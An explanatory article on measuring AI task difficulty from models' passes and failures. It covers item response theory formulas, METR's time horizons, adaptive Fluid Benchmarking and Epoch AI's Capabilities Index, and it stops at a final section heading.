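# Estimating task difficulty from machine performance instead of human judgment

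## Why forecasters want a measure of difficulty that does not rest on human judgment

AI forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular tasks, such as repairing a large program or finding an exploitable flaw in a web browser. To do this, they need to know roughly how difficult each task is, and they usually rely on human judgment. Experts rate the task, sort test questions into tiers, or guess how long a professional would need. Forecasters then expect AI systems to take longer to master the tasks that experts find harder.

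An alternative is to estimate a task's difficulty from which AI models have passed it and which have failed. A task that only the most capable models pass counts as hard, regardless of how people rate it. The idea comes from educational testing, where statistical models known as item response theory estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together, using only the students' results.

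The choice of difficulty measure matters most when forecasting dangerous capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. If a developer expects a capability in 2030 and it arrives in 2027, the developer has three fewer years to prepare.

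### Hard for experts, so late for machines

Many computer scientists would have made this inference twenty years ago, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. They would have said that there would be plenty of warning about AI risk, because AI would first solve major mathematics problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems (seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize), and that would be the time to panic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of roughly that rank was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

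Models' scores have also risen quickly on tests that experts wrote to be hard. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them, and an item is one of those questions or tasks, which a model either passes or fails. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 items from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. Twenty-two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was allowed to use tools, so the scores are not quite comparable, but tools are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

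FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely challenging mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, is the clearer case because it has a forecast on record. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Misjudged difficulty explains less of this than it first appears to. Phan and colleagues did not expect the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to stay hard for long, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Todd attributes the FrontierMath miss partly to pace. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Only one of his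 reasons concerns difficulty itself. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight, and had put the chance of a Millennium-type result by December 2027 at 7%. He was judging which kinds of thinking are hard by how they look to people, and he was badly wrong.

People do not always guess late. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers a survey in which the median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the result on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, by 20 percentage points. If people always erred by the same amount, a forecaster could correct their judgments by shifting every predicted date by that amount, but no single shift can correct errors that are near zero on one test and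 large on another.

### Three things people call difficulty

Part of the trouble is that "difficult" has three meanings here, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Human-judged difficulty is a person's rating or guess of how hard a task is. Expert tiers and school grades belong here. It is cheap, since nobody has to do the task, but it reflects what is hard for people, for reasons that may not carry over. One sample item from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Hardly anyone could answer it. What makes it hard, though, is mainly that few people have read the relevant anatomy, and a model trained on a large share of the scientific literature may not have that handicap. (Models of the time failed it too, since the exam admitted only questions that they failed. They need not have failed for the same reason.)

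Human completion time is how long people with the right skills take to finish a task, or how long someone estimates they would take. It is a better measure because someone can time it with a clock. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, bases its best-known measure on it. Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes in that study, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that took professionals that long. At 80% success, models' horizons were four to six times shorter.

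Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people still requires choosing which people to time. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the people who maintained the code with outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so the same task could be rated as a five-minute or an eighty-minute task depending on who was timed. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted, which makes sense if models, like contractors, start without knowing the code.

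Forecasters want to know how capable a model has to be before it will probably succeed at a task. In METR's data, a regression of average model success on the logarithm of the time a task takes humans gives an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Human time is therefore a good guide on average over a range from one second to thirty hours. It can be a poor guide for a single task because, as Kwa and colleagues themselves warn, tasks with the same human time vary widely in how difficult they are for models. They also found that, at equal length, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with scarce resources or a changing environment. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that people can very quickly do some simple tasks of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that AI systems fail, while other tasks would take a person an extremely long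 time and an AI system very little.

A time horizon therefore combines machines' passes and failures with a difficulty scale that METR based on human working time. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with item response theory, which derives difficulty ratings from the test takers' results.

### What happens when the tests run out

Measuring human time also becomes expensive and unreliable for the longest tasks, which forecasters most want to study.

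METR's study used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours, and the researchers still had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves. Timing five people on a single month-long task, at about 167 hours each, would take 835 hours, a third of that total. This helps explain why long tasks are scarce in the collection and why their times are more often guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

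That interval is wide partly because of saturation, which happens when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. As Epoch AI explains in its account of how to combine benchmarks, a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, so a benchmark can only compare models while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Models now pass through the middle quickly. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which the benchmark's makers intended as the hardest tier. At 98%, the passes and failures can no longer show whether the problems that experts put in the top tier were hard for this model in the way the experts supposed.

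### Rating tasks the way chess sites rate puzzles

Chess websites rate puzzles as well as players by treating each attempt as a game between the two. A player who solves the puzzle gains rating points and the puzzle loses some. If the player fails, the points move the other way. An unexpected result moves more points than an expected one. After enough attempts, the puzzle has a rating on the same scale as the players, without an expert having to judge how hard it is. Epoch AI uses this comparison for AI, where each model gets one number for its capability, like a player's rating, and each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty, like a puzzle's.

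The raw material is a response matrix, a table of results with one row per model and one column per item, usually with gaps where nobody ran a model on an item. Here is a small invented one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | fail | fail | not run | fail |
| Model B | pass | fail | not run | fail |
| Model C | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Model D | pass | pass | pass | fail |

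Half of the models that tried item 2 passed it, and the same is true of item 3. But only the two stronger models tried item 3, and model C, which passed item 2, failed item 3. Item 3 is therefore probably harder, which pass rates alone would not show. Comparing the items correctly requires estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together, as item response theory does. The resulting difficulty estimate for each item is its machine-derived difficulty.

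There are good reasons to use that number in forecasts. It measures what the forecaster is asking about, while human ratings and human working time are only proxies for it. It takes little extra work to get, because developers and testers already run models on benchmarks. It also puts tasks and models on the same scale, so forecasters who know how fast the best models are improving can try to estimate when those models will be able to do a given task. Researchers can still convert the result into familiar units. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, uses models' performance on tasks to predict how long those tasks take people.

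All of this assumes that tasks that are hard for one model are generally hard for others. Otherwise, a single rating per task would mean little. METR's data provides some evidence for the assumption, since the average correlation between models in which tasks they could complete was about 0.73. That is high enough to make a common scale worth trying, though one number per task still misses a fair amount. Epoch AI concedes that reducing a model to a single number is an over-simplification.

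A serious standing objection is that a puzzle nobody has solved gets no useful rating. On a chess site, its rating would rise with every failed attempt, so it would mostly reflect how many people had tried. Item 4 in the table has the same problem. It may be slightly too hard for model D, or no model may solve it for another twenty years, and the four failures fit both possibilities equally well. Forecasters care most about tasks like item 4, because once a model has passed a task, there is no need to forecast when the first one will.

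Humanity's Last Exam checked the difficulty of its questions against machines as well as experts. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts to stump leading models, and only the roughly 13,000 questions that succeeded went on to human review. Early scores were therefore low, which Phan and colleagues describe as "partially by design". They attributed the few correct answers to noise and cautioned that small changes near zero would not be strong evidence of progress. The exam thus began with a response matrix made almost entirely of failures. Models answered some of those questions within two years and still have not answered others, but no one could have predicted which from the failures alone. Estimating the difficulty of such a question requires other data, perhaps from similar tasks that some model has passed. Someone then has to decide which tasks count as similar, and that may bring back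 human judgment.

Whether the method is worth the effort therefore depends on how much machine-derived difficulty differs from experts' rankings of the same tasks and, where they differ, whether it better predicts when models first succeed.

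## How item response theory infers difficulty from passes and failures

Item response theory estimates difficulty from a response matrix, which records whether each AI model passed or failed each item. It gives each model one number, its ability, and each item one to three numbers, the most important of which is difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the difference between them largely determines how likely the model is to pass the item.

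### The Rasch formula

In the simplest version of the theory, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp means raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If ability equals difficulty, the power is zero and the chance is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model, because each item has only one number, or the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

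| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The left column is measured in logits. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and under the Rasch formula the natural logarithm of the odds equals ability minus difficulty. When a model gains one logit of ability, its odds on every item rise by a factor of about 2.7. The change in percentage points depends on the starting chance, so 50% becomes 73%, while 95% becomes 98%. This is also why Todd remarks that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. For a single item, those steps are 0.71 and 0.81 logits.

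### Two tasks with the same pass rate

Suppose two tasks each have a pass rate of 50%. Models with abilities of −1 and 0 tried task X, and models with abilities of 1 and 2 tried task Y, with equal numbers at each level. The analyst knows these abilities from other tasks, which all the models tried. The best-fitting Rasch difficulty is the one at which the formula predicts as many passes as occurred. For task X it is −0.5, which gives the weaker models a 38% chance of passing and the stronger ones 62%, for an average of 50%. The same reasoning gives task Y a difficulty of 1.5.

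A model of ability 1 will therefore pass X about 82% of the time and Y about 38% of the time. The pass rates matched only because stronger models tried Y. A forecaster who looked only at the pass rates would expect models to master the two tasks at about the same time, although Y requires two logits more ability.

The difficulty estimates become more precise with more attempts. With one model at each ability level, the standard error of each difficulty would be about 1.5 logits, and the gap between the tasks could easily be due to chance. With fifty models at each level, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 logits.

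If every model had tried every item, the Rasch formula would rank the items in the same order as their pass rates and add little beyond a convenient scale. But AI results are rarely that complete. Developers tend to test new models on new, hard benchmarks and stop using old ones. The models that try hard items therefore tend to be strong, which raises the pass rates and makes those items look easier than they are.

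### Slopes, guesses and bad questions

Under the Rasch formula, a task's difficulty does not depend on which models passed it, so Task X gets a difficulty of −0.5 even if only the weaker models passed. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) describes a difference between items that this can hide. Two items might both have a 10% pass rate, but on one the passes are spread randomly among good and bad test takers, while on the other they all come from the best. Only the second item provides information about ability.

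The two-parameter formula captures the difference with a second number for each item, its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, or slope, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Setting it to 1 for every item gives the Rasch formula. A model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of passing if the slope is 0.5, and an 88% chance if the slope is 2.

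Once slopes differ, "harder" stops meaning the same thing for every model. Here are two invented items:

| | Item P: difficulty 0, slope 0.5 | Item Q: difficulty 0.5, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for a model of ability −1 | 38% | 5% |
| Chance for a model of ability 2 | 73% | 95% |
| Ability needed for a 90% chance | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Item Q is harder by definition, because a model needs more ability to have an even chance of passing it. But models will pass Q reliably long before they pass P reliably. Someone forecasting when AI will do a task nine times out of ten needs to know the slope as well as the difficulty. Without the slope, they could wrongly predict that models will reach that level on P first.

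A slope can be negative, which means that weaker test takers pass the item more often than stronger ones, usually because something is wrong with the item. Martínez-Plumed's team ran 128 classifiers (programs that sort data points into categories) on 200 points, after adding random noise to 10% of them. Twenty items had negative slopes, and they were exactly the noisy ones. These items also distorted the ability estimates. Many real classifiers ranked above an imaginary one that always gave the answer in the key, because passing an item with a negative slope lowers a classifier's estimated ability. When the researchers removed the twenty items, the imaginary classifier rose to the top. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) also reports faulty items with negative slopes in SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of reading comprehension questions. The item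 with the most negative slope is a question about why demand for rentals fell, and the answer key gives the reason as a rise in demand for better housing.

Multiple-choice tests add a further complication, because a test taker who knows nothing can still pick the right option. The three-parameter formula gives each item a floor to allow for this:

P = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

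A multiple-choice item with four options should have a guessing parameter of about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of passing, halfway between 25% and 100%.

That interpretation suits exam candidates better than machines. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues got fitted values of 0.18, 0.71, 0.05 and almost zero for four sample items from a three-category problem, where blind guessing might suggest a floor of about a third. They concluded that the parameter had lost its original meaning and was an extra degree of freedom that helped the curves fit. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used a ceiling, a "feasibility" parameter that caps the chance of success on each item. If a question is ambiguous or has a wrong answer in the key, even a very strong model may never have more than, say, a 60% chance of success.

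Each added parameter makes the formula more realistic, but an item's parameters all have to come from the same column of passes and failures. If only twenty models have tried an item, the column may not contain enough information to estimate its difficulty well, let alone its slope and floor.

### Finding the numbers that fit

The analyst starts without knowing the abilities or the difficulties, so they try candidate values and check how well these account for the results. For any set of candidate values, the formula gives the probability of a pass in each cell of the response matrix. The analyst takes that probability if the model passed and one minus that probability if it failed, skipping empty cells. The product of all these numbers is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly this table if the candidate values were correct.

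Take task X again, with one weak model that failed and one stronger model that passed. At a difficulty of −0.5 the likelihood is 0.62 × 0.62, or 0.39. At a difficulty of 1 it is 0.88 × 0.27, or 0.24. No other difficulty does better than −0.5. (Multiplying in this way assumes that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, one result carries no further information about another, which is often untrue of language models.)

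Joint maximum likelihood is the most direct way to fit the whole table. It finds the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed passes and failures most probable. The analyst can start by guessing each model's ability from the number of items it passed, then estimate the difficulties from those abilities, re-estimate the abilities from the difficulties, and repeat until the estimates barely change. The method is simple and works even when some results are missing. But it spreads the difficulties too far apart, especially on short tests, and adding more models to the table does not fix this because each one adds another ability to estimate.

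Maximum likelihood also fails on perfect scores. If a model passes everything, a higher ability always fits better, so the estimate becomes infinite. The same happens to the difficulty of an item that no model passes. The invented results of models A to D are an extreme case because they fall into a perfect order: A, item 1, B, item 2, C, item 3, D, item 4. Of the items it tried, each model passed all those below it and failed all those above it. Widening the gaps always makes these results more probable, so the likelihood has no peak and there are no finite estimates. Most real tables avoid this problem because they contain upsets, in which a weak model passes an item that a stronger one fails. The method needs upsets because their frequency shows how far apart the models and items are.

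Marginal maximum likelihood treats the models' abilities as random draws from a bell curve and averages over all the values they might take. The analyst then has only the item parameters to estimate, and scores the models afterwards. Assuming a bell curve is natural for a large population of schoolchildren, but less obviously right for AI models, which come in families and generations.

In Bayesian fitting, the analyst gives every unknown a prior, a distribution of values that seem plausible before seeing any results, and then updates it using the results. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, one way to do this, a computer draws thousands of sets of abilities and difficulties, roughly in proportion to their probability given the priors and the data. If an item's difficulty falls between 1.2 and 1.9 in 95% of the draws, that range describes the uncertainty in the estimate. Variational inference is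 faster and approximates the updated distributions with simple bell curves. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019) fitted the same human test results by variational inference and by marginal maximum likelihood. The difficulties typically differed by about 0.16, which is small enough that the choice between these two methods probably matters less than the data.

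A prior also keeps the estimates for perfect scores finite. An item that no model has passed therefore gets a finite difficulty, but the value depends largely on the prior.

The number of models limits how precisely any method can estimate an item's difficulty. Lalor and colleagues note that researchers usually fit these formulas to hundreds or thousands of people, who answer at most 100 questions. AI evaluations instead have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models. Even if each of a hundred models had a 50% chance of passing a Rasch item, which is the most informative case, the standard error of its difficulty would be 0.2 logits. Items that only a few models pass tend to be the interesting ones, and their standard errors are considerably larger.

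### Why only differences have meaning

If an analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted chances of passing. The results therefore cannot determine the zero of the scale, which is arbitrary. In the two-parameter formula, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts set both by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

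A difficulty of 1.5 has meaning only relative to other values from the same fit, such as an ability of 1 or another item's difficulty of −0.5. It can't be compared with a 1.5 from a different fit unless the two fits share some models or items that can link their scales. Lalor and colleagues estimated difficulties for the same items from people and from machines. Because each set of difficulties is interpretable only in relation to its own population of test takers, they compared the rank orders instead of subtracting one set from the other.

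The same requirement applies within a single table. With tasks X and Y, the analyst can place one pair of models above the other only because all four models also tried some other tasks. If the table contained only X and Y, nothing would link the two pairs, and the data would fit equally well if X were the harder task.

### From exam candidates to neural networks

Psychologists and statisticians developed these formulas for people. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service published an early two-parameter version in 1952, and Rasch's one-parameter model followed in 1960. Allan Birnbaum set out the theory of the logistic versions in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968). He assumed no particular distribution of ability, and expected the chance of success to rise steadily with ability in most cases of interest. The methods spread in the late 1970s and 1980s, as personal computers made fitting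 the models practical, and large admissions tests such as the GRE came to rely on them.

In an early application to machine learning, before their 2016 paper, Martínez-Plumed's group tried the method only on random forests, varying the number of decision trees. As expected, forests with more trees had higher ability. The 2016 paper covered 128 classifiers from fifteen families, and the results were less regular. On a set of heart disease data, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each case by looking at the most similar known cases, was the best of nine on easy and medium items but second-worst on the hardest, a difference that a single ability score would have hidden. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) developed this into a general way to compare classifiers by plotting each one's success rate against item difficulty.

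Language datasets can have hundreds of thousands of items, too many to pay people to answer, so Lalor and colleagues used neural networks instead, which they called artificial crowds. They trained 1,000 small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 1,000 more to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. To get a wide spread of abilities, they gave each network a random portion of the training data and corrupted some of the labels. The networks' right and wrong answers formed the response matrix.

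The fitted difficulties often look sensible. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for language researchers, lists a difficulty of −2.46 for a review calling a film the "stupidest, most insulting" of early 2002. Another negative review, "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", has a difficulty of 1.78, presumably because half of it sounds like praise. But the researcher chooses which AI systems to include, and a different set could yield different estimates. The tutorial lists this as a weakness of the method, since the population of systems is often arbitrary and each system's estimated ability depends on the abilities of the others.

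Rodriguez and colleagues used results from the 161 systems that researchers had already submitted to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. Each system answered 11,873 questions, for a total of 1.9 million results. They hid 10% of the results, fitted the formulas to the rest, and tested how well the formulas predicted the hidden results. All four versions they tried, from the Rasch formula to more complex ones, separated passes from failures better than an ordinary regression that also used features of the questions. Rankings by ability were also somewhat more stable than rankings by accuracy, particularly on small samples of questions.

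This is good evidence that the numbers measure something real. But the hidden results came from the same systems as the visible ones, and predicting how an already-tested system will do on one more question is much easier than the forecaster's task of predicting how a stronger, future system will do.

That same year, in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Clara Vania and colleagues used the predictions of 18 language models to find which of 29 datasets could still distinguish between strong models. The sentence-inference dataset that Lalor and colleagues had used two years earlier seemed saturated. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was among the best at separating the leading models.

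### Fluid Benchmarking

By 2025 HellaSwag had the same problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tracked the model OLMo2-7B during training and found that its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stopped showing a clear trend over the last 30% of the run. To fix this, the paper proposes Fluid Benchmarking, which borrows adaptive testing from computerized exams, where each answer determines the next question.

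They took the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. For each benchmark, they fitted the two-parameter formula using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which gave every item a difficulty and a slope. Those values then stay fixed. When a new model arrives, the program gives it an item, estimates its ability from the answer, picks the remaining item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats until it reaches a set number of items.

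"Most informative" has a precise meaning. The Fisher information of an item is

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

and the more of it a test contains, the smaller the error in the ability estimate. It is largest when P is one half. With a slope of 1, an item that the model has an even chance of passing carries 0.25 units, while one that it will pass 95% of the time carries less than 0.05, so it takes about five such easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item. Doubling the slope at even odds quadruples the information. The program thus gives weak models easy items and strong models hard ones, and it mostly avoids items with shallow slopes. Many of the latter turn out to have errors in their answer keys. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random sample of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and the adaptive sample contained 0.01.

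To test the method, Hofmann and colleagues used six models whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. They excluded these models and their close relatives from the original fit. They evaluated between 61 and 94 copies of each model on all six benchmarks, which produced more than 13 million individual results. To measure validity, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability, and counted how many places off the prediction was. To measure variance, they compared how much the score jumped around during training with its overall change. A perfectly smooth climb would score about 1. Lower values are better on both measures.

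| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (places off) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The middle column of scores shows how much each of the method's two parts contributes. At 100 items, most of the gain in validity comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, and most of the reduction in variance comes from choosing items adaptively. At 500 items, the advantage in validity almost disappears, but the scores still vary much less. Ability estimated from only 50 adaptively chosen items has higher validity and lower variance than accuracy on the full benchmarks. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's estimated ability kept rising until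 the end of training, even after its accuracy leveled off, so the model was still improving.

This result is useful for forecasting because difficulties estimated from one set of models helped to measure others. However, the models were fairly similar. All six were open models of up to 65 billion parameters, and the experiment does not show that the difficulties would hold for systems far more capable than the original 102. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model would soon reach items whose difficulties the program cannot distinguish. They recommend refitting regularly as new results come in.

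They also put all six benchmarks on one scale, which made validity substantially worse. During training, the model Amber-6.7B became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but its estimated ability on that test rose on the shared scale. The fit had hidden the decline by giving most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. A capability index, which places many benchmarks on a single scale, could hide a decline in the same way.

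## How capability indices put whole benchmarks on one scale

A capability index gives each AI model a single score that combines many benchmarks, after estimating how hard each benchmark is. Building one from individual items would require knowing which items each model passed, and those results are not available for many benchmarks. Average scores are much easier to find, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each benchmark as one large item and each model's average score as the model's chance of passing it. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

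### One curve per benchmark

The formula is the two-parameter one from item response theory, with a benchmark in place of the item and "capability" as the name for ability:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Ho and colleagues started from the idea that accuracy stays near zero while a benchmark is too hard, then rises roughly in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. The S-shaped curve smooths the corners at the two ends of that line. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores equally well, so the choice of curve is largely a matter of convenience.

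The slope of a benchmark also reflects how much its items differ in difficulty. In one invented benchmark of Rasch items, every item has a difficulty of 0. In another, half the items have a difficulty of −3 and half 3. A model of ability 0 scores 50% on both, but a model of ability 1 scores 73% on the first and only 55% on the second. The second benchmark has a shallower slope, so it takes longer to saturate.

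Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks itself, using a consistent method. The rest of the scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models under different conditions. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, the researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would contain.

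The fit takes a few seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values, known as regularization, keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

As in item response theory, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

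### Linking benchmarks that share no models

Three mathematics benchmarks show how the method fills the gaps. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME has problems in the style of an American high-school competition. FrontierMath, the benchmark on which forecasters went wrong, is much harder. In the results Epoch AI charted for these three when it launched the ECI, no model had a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath.

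Nobody had compared GSM8K and FrontierMath directly, but both can be compared with the mock AIME. Five models had scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. Many newer models had scores on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath, including GPT-5, which scored 87% and 25%. The mock AIME is therefore harder than GSM8K, and FrontierMath is harder than the mock AIME, so FrontierMath is harder than GSM8K. The full fit uses all such chains at once, across every benchmark in the table.

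The order of benchmarks by difficulty is easier to estimate than the distances between them. All five models that link GSM8K to the mock AIME scored between 1% and 7% on the mock AIME. These scores show that the mock AIME is much harder than GSM8K, but they are too close to zero to give more than a rough idea of how much harder. Scores in the middle range on both benchmarks would give a far better estimate. Other benchmarks in the table also help if enough models have been tested on several of them. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer results, more of the capability estimates were implausibly high or low, though the overall results hardly changed.

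### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

The ECI now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses the same formula, but Epoch AI changed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

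| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range on ARC-AGI in about a year and on WeirdML in two and a half. A forecaster who knew only that the two benchmarks were equally difficult could not predict this difference.

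In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Álvarez and Barry (2026) give two reasons in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*: its uncertainty estimates are better justified, and it allows direct comparisons between models. The computer draws thousands of sets of values, and a model's ECI is now its average capability across them. The share of draws in which one model comes out ahead of another gives the probability that it is more capable. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

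Under least squares, an error of four percentage points counts the same anywhere on the scale. The new Bayesian version assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less toward either end. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they differ by about 4 when it is 95%. Scores near the ceiling therefore count more than they did under least squares.

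Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so its program records these as 0.1% and 99.9%. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% raises a model's estimated capability more than recording it as 99% would, even though the model's answers are the same. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

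To get an ECI, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A model with only very high or very low scores would be hard to place. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Once GPT-6.2 Astra was released, it and Fable 5.2 held the top two places. Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The ECI measures performance on benchmarks, so anyone forecasting a particular kind of work still has to find out how that work relates to those benchmarks.

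New results can also change the published score of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 when Epoch AI first analyzed GPT-6 Astra, and 166 in the standings that Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so anyone recording a forecast in ECI points should note which version of the index they used.

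Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive at any level. This is hard to check. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, but warn that their data on early models are sparse. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability only if the assumed curve is right, and a straight line fitted the scores just as well.

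### Separate scores for mathematics and software

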